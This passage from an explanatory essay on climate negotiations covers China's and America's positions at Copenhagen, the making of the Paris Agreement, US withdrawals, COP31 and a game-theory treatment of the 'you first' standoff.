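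He also could not guarantee it. The House of Representatives had passed a climate bill in June 2009, but the Senate had not, and in November the administration conceded that Congress would not pass one before the conference. After the Senate's 95 to 0 vote in 1997, no president could safely promise other countries something senators had not accepted, and the American negotiators would not go beyond the bill. The Senate dropped the effort in 2010.

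### China's offer in tonnes

China offered to cut its carbon intensity, which is emissions per unit of economic output. Its total emissions would still depend on how fast its economy grew.

If its output grew by 8 per cent a year, about what Chinese planners then aimed for, China could keep its promise in full while its emissions rose by between 74 and 90 per cent from 2005 to 2020. Output would multiply by 1.08 to the power of 15, or 3.17, over those fifteen years. Emissions would then be 3.17 × 0.60, or 1.90 times their 2005 level, if intensity fell by 40 per cent, and 3.17 × 0.55, or 1.74 times, if it fell by 45 per cent.

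| Growth in output, 2005–2020 | Emissions in 2020 if China kept its pledge (2005 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 6% a year | 132–144 |
| 8% a year | 174–190 |
| 10% a year | 230–251 |

Emissions would have stayed level only if the economy had grown by about 3.5 to 4 per cent a year, and nobody expected growth that slow. Assuming 8 per cent growth, India's offer would have let its emissions reach roughly two and a half times their 2005 level, though its emissions per person started much lower.

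Both offers had substance. Cutting intensity by 40 per cent over fifteen years requires a fall of more than 3 per cent a year, and China had refused any number in 1997. China's offer was also similar in size to Argentina's ten years earlier, which would have let emissions rise with the square root of output. Under that formula, an economy that grew to 3.17 times its size could emit 1.78 times as much, which is within the range China's offer allowed. But Argentina had wanted its formula to be binding, whereas China was describing a domestic policy.

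The United States could not have accepted a binding limit in December 2009 even if China had, because Obama did not have the votes in Congress. Dadush, Eidelman and Smith (2009), in *After Copenhagen*, thought that evidence of serious Chinese and Indian obligations might help there later, which gives some support to taking the American condition at face value. China's refusal of a cap after 2020 is the most telling item in the table. A government that objects only because others must go first should be able to name some later date or condition for its own turn, and Copsey found China closed to the possibility. In China's defence, rich countries had a poor record by then. Canada was already far above its Kyoto limit, and the United States had no limit at all.

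### The verification dispute

The Bali plan called for developing countries' actions to be "measurable, reportable and verifiable", but it did not specify who would verify them. The Obama administration wanted outsiders to check what China reported. China was willing to let outsiders check foreign-funded projects, but regarded measures it funded itself as its own business.

The issue was more serious because China offered an intensity target, which outsiders can check only if they have reliable figures for output as well as emissions. Suppose a country reports that intensity has fallen by 40 per cent, but its economy is 10 per cent smaller than its statistics show. The true fall is then only 33 per cent, and measuring emissions alone would not reveal the difference.

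Chinese officials feared intrusive foreign monitoring of their industry. Chuck Hagel had raised much the same fear for American companies in 1997.

The deadlock eased on the afternoon of Thursday 17 December, when China shifted more on international scrutiny than it did on limits in the whole two weeks. Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, announced that the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020 if the major economies were open about what they were doing. Down To Earth reported that He Yafei, China's deputy foreign minister, then told reporters that China could discuss international scrutiny as long as this did not infringe Chinese sovereignty.

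The compromise required international verification only for developing countries' actions that had foreign support. Each country would measure and check its other actions itself and report the results every two years, "with provisions for international consultations and analysis" under clearly defined guidelines that would ensure respect for national sovereignty (UNFCCC, 2009).

Nobody had written the guidelines for "consultations" and "analysis". The first word suggested that outsiders could ask questions and the second that experts could study the numbers, but neither gave anyone a right to inspect a factory or declare a country in breach. So Obama could tell senators that foreigners would see China's figures, while Premier Wen Jiabao could tell his colleagues that there would be no inspectors. Lin and Buhi (2010), in *The Copenhagen Accord and the Silent Incorporation of the Polluter Pays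 Principle*, emphasise that the text requires no international surveillance, a point China had bargained hard for.

### The leaders' meeting

Officials had been unable to finish a text for their leaders. Earlier in the year, the draft under the convention had reached nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets marking disputed text. The presidents and prime ministers who arrived on Thursday found most of the hard questions still open. That night a group of them asked the Danish hosts to shorten the documents to a few pages. The short draft still included a goal of cutting world emissions by 50 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050.

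About 25 leaders met in a small conference room on Friday 18 December, and someone accidentally recorded them. Mother Jones (2010) attributed the recording to a microphone that politicians had forgotten to turn off. In May 2010, Rapp, Schwägerl and Traufetter used the sound files in the German magazine Der Spiegel to reconstruct about an hour and a half of the talks. In *The Copenhagen Tapes*, Pielke (2010) directed readers to the published audio, in which most of the leaders speak English.

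Wen was not in the room. He Yafei sat opposite Obama in Wen's place and repeatedly asked for more time to consult the premier. The draft still had X and Y in place of the percentage cuts for industrialised and emerging countries. Angela Merkel, now Germany's chancellor, wanted the figures filled in. An Indian delegate objected that this would prejudge the options, and Merkel answered that India did not want anything legally binding. He Yafei backed the Indian delegate. Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's prime minister, pointed out that India itself had proposed figures for industrialised countries, and an unidentified speaker protested that India had done so that morning.

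The argument then turned to the 50 per cent goal. Merkel told the Chinese that emissions in developing countries would have to fall even if rich countries cut theirs to nothing. He Yafei replied, "We cannot accept it."

Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, lost his temper and accused China of hypocrisy. He told the meeting that the West had pledged to cut its emissions by 80 per cent, and that China was answering that commitments applied to others but not to itself.

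China's refusal is easier to understand once the two percentages are put together. Suppose that the world emitted 100 units in the base year, 60 of them from developed countries and 40 from developing ones, which is roughly the division that Timothy Wirth had given the Senate in 1997. Halving the total leaves 50. If developed countries cut by 80 per cent, they keep 12, and developing countries get the remaining 38. That is slightly less than they emitted at the start and much less than they were emitting by 2009. The two goals together therefore implied a cap on developing countries as a group, though nobody had written one down. (Rapp and colleagues take the 50 per cent goal to mean that China would have to halve its own emissions. That does not follow, because the goal was for the world and did not allocate the cuts.)

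Obama spoke next. He told the Chinese that leaders of rich countries could not persuade their voters to cut emissions and send money abroad if there was "no sense of mutuality in this process". This was a milder version of Byrd and Hagel's demand. But he also proposed looking for a solution "outside of this multilateral setting", and he told Sarkozy that he would not stay until the next day.

He Yafei replied to Sarkozy that developed countries had produced more than 80 per cent of emissions over two hundred years of industrialisation, and that whoever had created the problem was responsible for it. He then asked for a few minutes to consult. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister in the chair, suspended the meeting for forty minutes, but it never resumed.

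### Five countries finish the text

One floor below, Wen had joined Manmohan Singh of India, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and Jacob Zuma of South Africa. Their countries had formed a negotiating group called BASIC, after their initials. Obama walked in shortly before seven in the evening, and the five leaders settled the final version. There is no recording of this meeting.

According to Rapp and colleagues, China and India removed everything that mattered to the Europeans, in particular the emissions targets, including the 50 per cent goal and the 80 per cent target for rich countries. The 80 per cent target would have required nothing directly from China or India, but it probably still worried them. Anyone could have combined it with a limit on warming to work out how much developing countries could still emit. China could also expect to be a rich country by 2050, when the target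 might apply to it. Both motives are inferences, and the second would apply more to China than to India.

Five countries made the final changes to the accord, and the others had to accept or reject them, but a much larger group had worked on the text through Thursday night and Friday. The European Union, which had offered the largest cuts of any major emitter, was not present for the final changes. The American delegate later told the conference that about 30 countries had helped to develop the accord. Grenada's delegate, whose prime minister had taken part for the small islands, called the process "sincere and legitimate".

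The Copenhagen Accord recognises that warming should stay below 2°C, but sets no figure for world emissions and no date for them to peak. Annex I countries "commit to implement" targets for 2020, and developing countries "will implement" actions. Each country was to choose its own targets or actions and submit them by 31 January 2010, to be listed in two appendices that were still blank. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin calls this a bottom-up approach and names the United States as its most prominent advocate. Governments later built the Paris Agreement on this approach.

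Under the accord, developed countries also pledged close to $30 billion over 2010 to 2012 and accepted a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020. The accord set no date for turning the text into a treaty.

### "Takes note"

Obama announced the deal on Friday night and flew home. Many delegates learned of it from the internet. Rasmussen put it to the full conference at three on Saturday morning and asked delegates to read it and return with a decision in an hour.

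Tuvalu's delegate refused to accept the Copenhagen Accord, mainly because it was too weak, and compared the offer of finance to a bribe to betray his people. Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua objected that a few countries had written the text in private. Sudan's delegate compared the accord to the Holocaust, and several governments demanded that he withdraw the remark. All the developed countries, most developing ones, and the spokesmen for the African states, the least developed countries and the small islands wanted to adopt the accord, though they mostly called it inadequate.

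The accord's supporters could not outvote its opponents because the conference had no rule for voting. Its members had failed to agree on one since 1995, so they decided by consensus. On the first day, Papua New Guinea had proposed that a two-thirds majority should be enough. The American delegate put the number of opponents at "five or six", so the accord would have passed easily under that rule.

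Delegates reached a compromise at 10.35 in the morning, after hours of private talks that included Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general. The UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) opens with a single line in which the conference "takes note" of the text, meaning that it recorded the accord's existence without approving it. The accord created no duties under the convention. Countries that supported it could write to the secretariat to have their names added.

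China's delegate then questioned the legal significance of associating with a text that a "very small group" had negotiated, though his own premier had been in the group. He also opposed Australia's request that the conference put the accord into effect. China had obtained the text it wanted, and its delegate was now trying to keep the text's legal weight as low as possible.

Countries with more than 80 per cent of world emissions eventually signed up to the Copenhagen Accord. According to a footnote in the UNFCCC's official version, some attached their own interpretation of what they had joined. The Guardian later reported, citing leaked American embassy cables, that the United States had used threats and promises of aid to gather support.

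### The dispute over blame

Within days, two Britons who had been at the conference blamed China. Ed Miliband, the climate secretary, wrote that China had vetoed both the 50 per cent goal for the world and the 80 per cent goal for developed countries. Mark Lynas, a writer who had been advising the Maldives, claimed in a widely read Guardian article that he knew China had wrecked the deal because he had been in the room. By Christmas Eve, Prospect's *Final Copenhagen wrap-up* (2009) described "blame China" as the settled view and disputed it. It suggested that Wen had arrived less ready to wreck the talks than people now believed, and that the Chinese had been muddled as much as obstructive.

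The accusers and the accused agree on who turned down the 50 per cent goal. Chinese officials accused developed countries of stirring up discord among developing ones, and Wen blamed a lack of trust between nations. He Yafei made the fullest version of their case in his recorded speech, where he defended the refusal rather than denying it, arguing that those who had caused the problem should bear the burden of fixing it. India's delegate likewise complained of unfair treatment rather than of a false accusation.

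Critics of Denmark give a different account, mostly about procedure. When the conference opened, rumours were circulating of a "Danish text" that the hosts had shown to selected countries in November, and the Guardian published a leaked draft in the first week. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its fifteenth session* (2010) records that Rasmussen took over the presidency from Connie Hedegaard on 16 December. The same day, the presidency announced that it would table two texts of its own. Developing countries objected so strongly that delegates spent the whole day arguing about how to proceed, with two days left.

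Some delegates defended the Danes, pointing out that no president could negotiate from hundreds of bracketed pages and that someone had to write a shorter text. The failures of process help explain why the objectors were so angry on Saturday morning, and so why the conference only took note of the accord, but they don't explain why the accord contained no targets. Better chairmanship would not have given Obama a Senate majority or made He Yafei accept a goal he had instructions to refuse.

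The American role attracted more attention after the recording came out. Dialogue Earth judged that the recording implicated the United States along with China and India, arguing that once those two had rejected global targets, Obama took the opportunity to move towards the non-binding approach he already preferred. Rapp and colleagues are harsher and accuse him of stabbing the Europeans in the back. On the recording, he proposes to take the question elsewhere, which could as easily have been an attempt to rescue something from a stalled meeting.

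Outside analysts mostly spread the blame. Dadush and colleagues blame both the United States, whose lack of a mandate from Congress gave other large emitters less reason to commit themselves, and China, whose resistance to monitoring wasted time. They add that insisting on binding limits may have been a mistake, because governments might have offered more if they had known from the start that their pledges would not bind them. Lin and Buhi conclude that the United States and China both kept to their bottom lines. Ritter (2010) argues that every powerful state won because none yielded, and that hardly any of their governments expected voters to punish them for failing.

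These accounts draw on evidence of very different quality.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| China rejected the goal of halving world emissions | Audio of the leaders' meeting |
| India resisted filling in percentage targets | The same audio |
| Obama proposed to settle the targets elsewhere | The same audio |
| A handful of countries blocked formal adoption | Video of the plenary and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's notes |
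| China had the rich countries' own 80% goal removed | The word of participants, above all Miliband and Lynas; the final text fits it but does not show who asked |
| Wen stayed away because he felt slighted over a meeting he had not been invited to | Der Spiegel's reporting, without a named source |
| Which of the five leaders struck out which words | Participants' accounts only |

Even the audio covers only ninety minutes of about ten hours of talks, and most people know it through extracts. The quotations also differ between versions. Rapp and colleagues quote Merkel as exclaiming, "Then you don't want legally binding!", while Pop, in *Leaked tapes show EU leaders’ frustration at climate summit*, quotes her as saying "anything legally binding". The Indian reply differs more, probably because one version was translated into German and back. The meaning is the same in both. But the extracts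 in Der Spiegel include no Chinese demand to delete the 80 per cent goal. That alleged demand is the most damaging charge against China and the one that made Lynas's article famous.

The charge is probably true. Miliband and Lynas belonged to different delegations, the number did disappear, and China had a motive. But the charge supports a smaller conclusion than the one Lynas drew. If He Yafei had accepted both percentages, the accord would have contained two nonbinding goals for 2050, and the United States would still have had no climate law and no limit that its Senate would ratify. China kept the accord from being more ambitious, but a treaty with binding limits was out of reach before He Yafei sat down to negotiate.

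## How did the Paris Agreement get both sides to join, and what did it give up?

A year after Copenhagen, governments met in Cancún and wrote most of the leaders' accord into official decisions. By then more than 80 countries, including all the major economies, had made numerical pledges for 2020, according to *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Durban, South Africa* (2011), a briefing by the American think tank C2ES. The Cancún decisions brought the pledges of both rich and poor countries under the convention, but made none of them legally binding. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, recalls that many people had been bitterly disappointed to get only a political deal in 2009. They celebrated much the same package a year later because they had stopped expecting a treaty.

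The Cancún conference did not settle what would happen to Kyoto after 2012. Terra Daily's *Japan under fire for stance on Kyoto Protocol* reported from the conference that developing countries would agree to a worldwide deal only if rich countries also renewed Kyoto. Three rich countries had no intention of renewing it.

### Japan, Russia and Canada refuse new limits

Japan gave the fullest explanation in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan's position regarding the Kyoto Protocol* (2010). It pointed out that the United States and China produced 40 per cent of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide and had no Kyoto targets, while the countries with targets produced only 27 per cent. It argued that a second round would make this arrangement permanent, and called it "groundless" to believe that the United States and China would accept binding limits once developed countries had taken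 the lead.

In the same document, Japan said that either country was very unlikely to join a binding framework in the near future, so it was making its own binding limit depend on something it did not expect to happen. Instead, it pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020 if others joined a fair framework. In November 2013, with its nuclear reactors shut after the Fukushima accident, it replaced that pledge with one that allowed a rise of about 3 per cent.

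Russia's negotiator, Alexander Bedritsky, told the 2011 conference in Durban that Kyoto could not solve the problem "without the participation of key emitters", the environmental group Bellona (2011) reported. The next year, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, the Russian foreign ministry said that the obligations of rich and poor countries could differ but had to be in a single document. Robert Byrd had asked for nearly the same thing in 1997. Russia's emissions had fallen with the Soviet economy and were still far below their 1990 level, so cost does not obviously explain its refusal.

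Cost explains more of Canada's decision. On 12 December 2011, the day after the Durban conference closed, its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada was leaving the protocol altogether. DW's *Quitting Kyoto* (2011) reported him as saying that Kyoto could not work because it "does not cover the world's largest two emitters". But Kent also told parliament that his government had said since 2006 that it would not implement the protocol, according to IISD (2011), a research institute. Canada's emissions were far above its limit, and leaving spared it from buying allowances to cover the excess. It retained its pledge to cut emissions to 17 per cent below 2005 levels by 2020, the same as the American pledge.

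### The bargain at Durban

The European Union committed to accept a second round of Kyoto limits if every major economy agreed to negotiate a binding treaty covering them all. The United States insisted that any such treaty include commitments from the large developing countries. C2ES reports that China, India and other emerging economies appeared to accept this for the first time.

Delegates settled the wording of the mandate in a huddle on the conference floor at three in the morning, more than a day after the talks should have ended. The new negotiation would produce "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" by 2015, and the result would be "applicable to all Parties". The United States cared more about the second phrase. The mandate did not mention common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle developing countries had used since 1992 to resist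 heavier duties.

Delegates could agree on the phrase "agreed outcome with legal force" because it had no established meaning. Bodansky, who once coordinated climate policy at the US State Department, calls it "purposefully obscurantist". European governments took it to mean a treaty. India had wanted to keep the option of an ordinary conference decision, and it could argue that the phrase covered a decision recording actions that had legal force under each country's own law.

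Europe had agreed to go first in return for a promise to talk, but it gave up little. The countries willing to take second-round limits produced only about 15 per cent of world emissions, and Carnegie Endowment (2011) described the cuts on offer as quite low. The parties formally adopted the second round in a 2012 amendment, which set an overall cut of 18 per cent below 1990 levels for 2013 to 2020. Chinese delegates later cited a study that found the EU had already made a cut of that size by the end of 2012. Governments ratified the amendment so slowly that it did not take effect until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

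### China's policy after Copenhagen

At Copenhagen, China refused even to name a year in which its emissions would peak. Five years later it named one, mostly for domestic reasons.

In 2011 China's five-year plan turned the carbon-intensity pledge into a national target, a cut of 17 per cent by 2015, and the government divided it among the provinces. Earlier plans had set targets for energy use but not for carbon. Then, in January 2013, smog over Beijing reached more than twenty times the level the World Health Organization considered safe for a day's exposure. Air pollution became a political problem for the Communist Party, and much of it came from burning coal. In September the government ordered that coal's share of the country's energy fall below 65 per cent by 2017, and it stopped approving most new coal power stations around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. It also opened seven trial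 carbon markets in 2013 and 2014.

China's growth was slowing as well, from more than 10 per cent in 2010 to about 7 per cent in 2015. Coal use dipped after 2013, although it later rose above its 2013 level. China had also become the largest maker of solar panels and wanted customers for them. Chinese planners could now promise a peak in emissions without giving up much growth they still expected.

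In November 2014, in a joint announcement with President Obama, President Xi Jinping said that China's emissions would peak around 2030. China's formal pledge in June 2015 added a cut in carbon intensity of 60 to 65 per cent from 2005 to 2030, or about 4 per cent a year. Unlike the intensity target, the peak would stop emissions from rising after 2030 however fast the economy grew. But China did not say how high the peak would be, so its emissions could rise by any amount before then.

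### From "commitments" to "contributions"

Negotiators at the 2013 Warsaw conference had to ask countries to start preparing figures for the new treaty, and the draft invited all parties to prepare "intended nationally determined commitments". India, speaking for the BASIC countries, objected to having "all Parties" and "commitments" in the same sentence unless the text added "in accordance with Article 4 of the Convention", which would have brought back the two lists. China's delegate said that commitments were for developed countries and that developing countries would take "enhanced actions". Todd Stern, the American envoy, was astonished and said China was in a "Bali time warp", because the Durban mandate applied to everyone. Raman's *Fight over developed-developing country differentiation in 2015 'agreement'* describes the dispute from the developing countries' side.

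After a break of about an hour, India's delegate read out the solution, which was to replace "commitments" with "contributions, without prejudice to the legal nature of the contributions". This let China avoid the word "commitments", which it disliked, and let the United States avoid any reference to the lists. Both countries could now work out a figure before anyone had decided whether it would bind them.

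In Raman's account, negotiators argued almost entirely over whether to say "commitments" or "contributions". The words "nationally determined" were already in the draft and were much less disputed, although governments gave up more by accepting them. Governments had bargained over one another's emissions targets at Kyoto, but from Warsaw on each would choose its own, and most had done so before they arrived in Paris.

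### What the Paris Agreement requires

The agreement adopted on 12 December 2015 is a treaty, and its binding duties concern making pledges and reporting on them.

| Duty | Article | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare a pledge, submit it and keep one in place | 4.2 | Yes |
| Submit a new pledge every five years | 4.9 | Yes |
| Explain the pledge clearly enough for others to understand | 4.8 | Yes |
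| Report emissions and progress regularly | 13.7 | Yes |
| Pursue measures at home with the aim of achieving the pledge | 4.2 | Yes, though perhaps only collectively |
| Make each pledge stronger than the last | 4.3 | Doubtful, because the verb is "will" |
| Achieve the pledge | None | No |

The European Union knew that it could not get a duty to achieve the pledges, because that would have given the pledges the same status as Kyoto targets, which the United States, China and India had all rejected. It asked instead for a duty to "implement" them. A country would then have had to carry out its plan, but would not have broken the law if its emissions were still too high. The Americans thought this too close to a duty to achieve the pledges and refused. Under the final text, parties must pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their pledges. Bodansky points out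 that the word "aim" had already kept the 1992 target for rich countries from being binding.

The Paris Agreement still uses the words "developed" and "developing", and still expects money from developed countries, but it has no list of which countries belong to each group. Instead, Article 2.2 repeats the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and adds "in the light of different national circumstances", so what is expected of a country can change as the country does. Article 4 gives every party the same duty to submit pledges, but recommends that developed countries set absolute targets for their whole economies and encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time.

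Article 13 created a single system of reporting and review, with flexibility for developing countries that need it because of limited capacity. Under the Durban rules, experts had carried out a "technical review" of rich countries' reports but only a "technical analysis" of poor countries' reports. China accepted the common system on terms that would have reassured He Yafei at Copenhagen, since the review must be "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respect national sovereignty. Outsiders can now examine China's figures on the same basis as America's, but cannot penalize either country.

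### One word on the last day

Article 4.4 of the text that the French hosts presented as final said that developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" by adopting absolute targets, while developing countries "should" continue their efforts. According to Balkinization's *the last minute correction to paris* (2015), a post on a legal blog, tired staff had reportedly put in "shall" by mistake. The American delegation objected, and the organisers changed the word to "should" in a short list of corrections just before the conference adopted the agreement.

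The United States needed the correction because Obama planned to join without a Senate vote, as American practice allows a president to do for some international agreements. Bodansky explains that US negotiators therefore wanted only obligations that were procedural, that the Senate had already approved in the 1992 convention, or that matched existing American law. A duty to submit reports was procedural, and a duty to pursue domestic measures was already in the convention. A duty to adopt an absolute emissions target was new and not procedural. With "shall" in the text, Obama would have had a much weaker case for bypassing the Senate, and the Senate would almost certainly have rejected the agreement.

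The United States and China formally joined on the same day, 3 September 2016. The agreement came into force two months later.

### Paris against the Byrd-Hagel wording

Under the Senate's first test, new limits for Annex I countries had to come with "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The Paris Agreement's wording passes this test because it mandates no new limits for any country. The uncorrected text would have failed because it required targets from developed countries but only recommended that developing countries make efforts.

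The agreement does worse if the pledges count as commitments. China's pledge had numbers and dates, but the agreement did not require China to meet them. The periods also differed, since the American pledge was for 2025 and the Chinese one for 2030. As Byrd had asked, Paris is tailored to each country's development, and the duty to submit a pledge starts at the same time for all countries, but the agreement lacks the binding targets he wanted. Jon Kyl had feared one timetable with lax figures for developing countries. That describes Paris fairly well, except that rich countries may choose lax figures too.

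The second test, serious harm to the American economy, is hard for Paris to fail because each country sets its own target. Any harm would come from a target that Washington had chosen. Later administrations still made the complaint. In 2025 the State Department rejected a UN report on the pledges, saying that environmental agreements "must not place undue burdens on the US", as The Nation's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reported.

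### What the pledges have delivered

Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with what is needed to meet the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. Its 2026 report projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges in full and keep up similar efforts afterwards, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If they also met all their promises to reach net zero emissions, warming would be about 2.1°C. UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will pass 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C, though temperatures could come back down later in the century.

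To keep that overshoot as small as possible, world emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent from 2025 to 2035, but the pledges add up to a fall of 11 to 15 per cent. World emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so the shortfall in 2035 would be about 18 to 20 billion tonnes, or roughly a third of 2025 emissions.

The 2025 report had projected less warming under the pledges, at 2.3 to 2.5°C. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, attributed the higher figure to the American withdrawal and upward revisions to past emissions. Because of the withdrawal, UNEP also stopped counting the American pledge and used current American policies instead, which is the main reason the gap between what countries promise and what their policies would achieve seemed to shrink.

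In September 2025, China pledged to cut its total emissions by at least 7 per cent from their peak by 2035. It had never before offered to cut its total emissions, and at Copenhagen it had refused to set such a target for any date. However, it has not said how high the peak will be, and a higher peak would make the target easier to meet. Analysts quoted by The Nation thought China could meet it easily, and found the new Russian and Turkish pledges weaker than what those countries' existing policies would deliver. None of the G20 members that had announced new pledges by November 2025 had strengthened its 2030 target, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025).

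UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, although part of that fall came from changes in method. UNEP also credits the agreement with a key role in lowering its projections over ten years, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Cheap solar panels and electric cars account for much of the fall, and it is hard to say how much of their spread the agreement caused. China had commercial reasons to build them and would probably have built a great many without it.

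### The United States leaves, returns and leaves again

President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and complained that China could go on increasing its emissions for 13 years. Under Article 28, no party could give notice in the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States therefore remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again thirty days later. Trump gave notice a second time in January 2025. The three-year bar had passed by then, so the withdrawal took effect after only the one-year notice period, in January 2026.

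That month he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved and no president had tried to leave before. An exit takes effect a year after formal notice, so the United States would remain a party until at least 2027. This step is harder to reverse, because only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, and American lawyers disagree over whether a later president could rejoin the convention under the Senate's 1992 vote or would need a new one.

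The way Obama joined made these exits easy. He accepted only terms that did not need the Senate's consent, so his successor could reverse the decision with his own signature. Senate approval might have made leaving politically harder, but it would not have guaranteed that the United States stayed in, as the order to leave the Senate-approved convention shows.

Trump's complaint about China was a version of the Senate's demand in 1997, but it is weak evidence that a stronger Chinese pledge would have kept him in. An administration that objected only to the imbalance could have stayed and lowered the American target, which the agreement does not clearly forbid. Trump's administration instead abandoned the target, withdrew, and cut support for renewable energy and electric cars. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country, according to NDTV. In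 the terms of the Berlin talks, the administration's position is closer to neither side accepting limits than to both accepting them together.

### Antalya

The 2026 conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Türkiye, on 22 November without an overall agreement. Vasilopoulos, in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*, calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen. The United States stayed away for the second year in a row.

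The main dispute was over whether the final text, the Antalya Pact, should repeat the 2023 Dubai promise to move away from fossil fuels, not over who should limit emissions first. The last draft did not mention fossil fuels, and the European Union, Britain, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to endorse it. Russia and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia had opposed any explicit reference to phasing them out. The Saudi negotiator argued that Arab countries had produced less than 2 per cent of past emissions and that industrialised countries should bear most of the responsibility. This repeated the "you first" argument. Saudi Arabia had also opposed the Berlin Mandate and the voluntary article at Kyoto.

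Turkish officials blamed Europe. Sources in the conference presidency said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference based on earlier decisions and that the EU had then raised objections about trade, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. As hosts, the Turks had an interest in that version. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank, also faulted rich countries, but over money for adaptation. It blamed objections from Saudi Arabia and Russia for the failure of the separate talks on cutting emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

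The damage was smaller than at Copenhagen. Delegates still adopted dozens of decisions on carbon markets, finance and other subjects, and every national pledge remained in place, because under Paris a country can set and keep its pledge without anyone else's agreement. For the same reason, the conference could not strengthen any country's pledge.

### Everyone's pledges or a few countries' limits

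Falkner (2016) defends Paris, arguing that the twenty years spent on mandatory cuts were misguided because governments will not accept from a treaty what their politics at home will not allow. Paris starts from what each government is willing to do. It also covers more of the world's emissions. The countries willing to accept limits in Kyoto's second round produced about 15 per cent of world emissions, so if all of them had cut by a fifth, and no factories had moved elsewhere, the world total would have fallen by only 3 per cent. Fully meeting today's pledges would lower the total by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030.

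Those figures somewhat overstate what Paris achieved, since countries may not deliver the cuts they pledged, and many would have made some of them anyway. The second problem applies to Kyoto too, because Europe had nearly met its new limit before the period began. Binding limits on both the United States and China would have been better, but they were not available in 2015. The Senate would not have ratified them, and in 2013 China was still refusing the word "commitments". Bodansky adds that if the pledges had been legally binding, governments might have offered less or stayed out.

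Critics can argue that countries that once refused to join now join but fail to deliver. UNEP's numbers partly support this. Inger Andersen, who runs the agency, said in 2025 that countries had tried three times to deliver on Paris and "each time they have landed off target". But most of the shortfall comes from the pledges themselves. If every country kept its pledge, warming would still reach 2.6°C, only 0.2°C less than under current policies and 1.1°C above the 1.5°C goal. (The 2025 report put the difference between pledges and policies at 0.3 to 0.5°C, with the American pledge still counted.) A government that sets its own target has little reason to break it, because it can pick one it expects to meet, as China seems to have done at Copenhagen. China reported cutting its carbon intensity by about 48 per cent by 2020, more than it had promised.

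So countries that are unwilling to limit their emissions now avoid it mainly by choosing weak targets, which is harder to spot than having no target. In 1997 anyone could tell that China had no limit. Now only an analyst with a model of the Chinese economy can judge whether a cut of 7 per cent from an unknown peak is a serious effort or a way to avoid one.

Binding limits would have been better in this respect only if they had held. Canada's did not, because Canada left Kyoto, and no other state penalised it. Paris certainly gave up reciprocity. Under binding limits, a government could have agreed to cut its emissions on condition that its rival did the same, and could have called any failure a breach. Under Paris, if China misses its 2035 target, it will not have broken a legal obligation to the United States, and the same would have been true of America's pledge had the United States stayed.

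## Why would each side wait for the other?

A government that says it will limit its emissions after its rival does may mean it. Or it may plan to benefit from the rival's cuts without making its own, or hope that the rival will give in and act alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these as different situations. Any of them can produce the standoff of 1995 to 2009, but the remedy for one may not work for another.

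### Three games

In each table below, countries A and B each either cut their emissions or refuse. Each cell gives A's result first and B's second, measured as benefit minus cost in arbitrary units.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each cut gives both countries 3, because they share a climate, and costs the country making it 5.

| | B cuts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **A refuses** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

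Suppose a cut by either side, A or B, gives both sides 3 but takes 5 from the side that makes it. If both cut, each gains 6 and loses 5, which leaves 1. If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting too and 3 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets −2 by cutting and 0 by refusing. Whatever B does, A does better by refusing, and the same is true for B. So both refuse and get 0, when each could have had 1 if both had cut.

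If a government in this position says "you first" and its rival does accept limits, its best choice is still to refuse, so a promise to follow would be false. The rival can work this out and doesn't go first. Yet both would gain from an enforceable deal that bound them together, since each would get 1 instead of 0. Either government could therefore be honest in offering to sign if the other signs too.

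The assurance game adds a penalty of 3 for a country that refuses to cut emissions while the other does. The penalty could be a tariff on the refusing country's exports.

| | B cuts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **A refuses** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Free riding now brings 3 minus 3, or 0, less than the 1 from cutting. Each country will therefore cut if it is sure the other will, but refuse if it expects the other to refuse, to avoid the −2 from cutting alone. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will cut. Cutting gives A an average of *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, and refusing gives it 0, so A cuts only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two governments that each thought the other 60 per cent likely to cut would both refuse, even though neither wanted to free ride.

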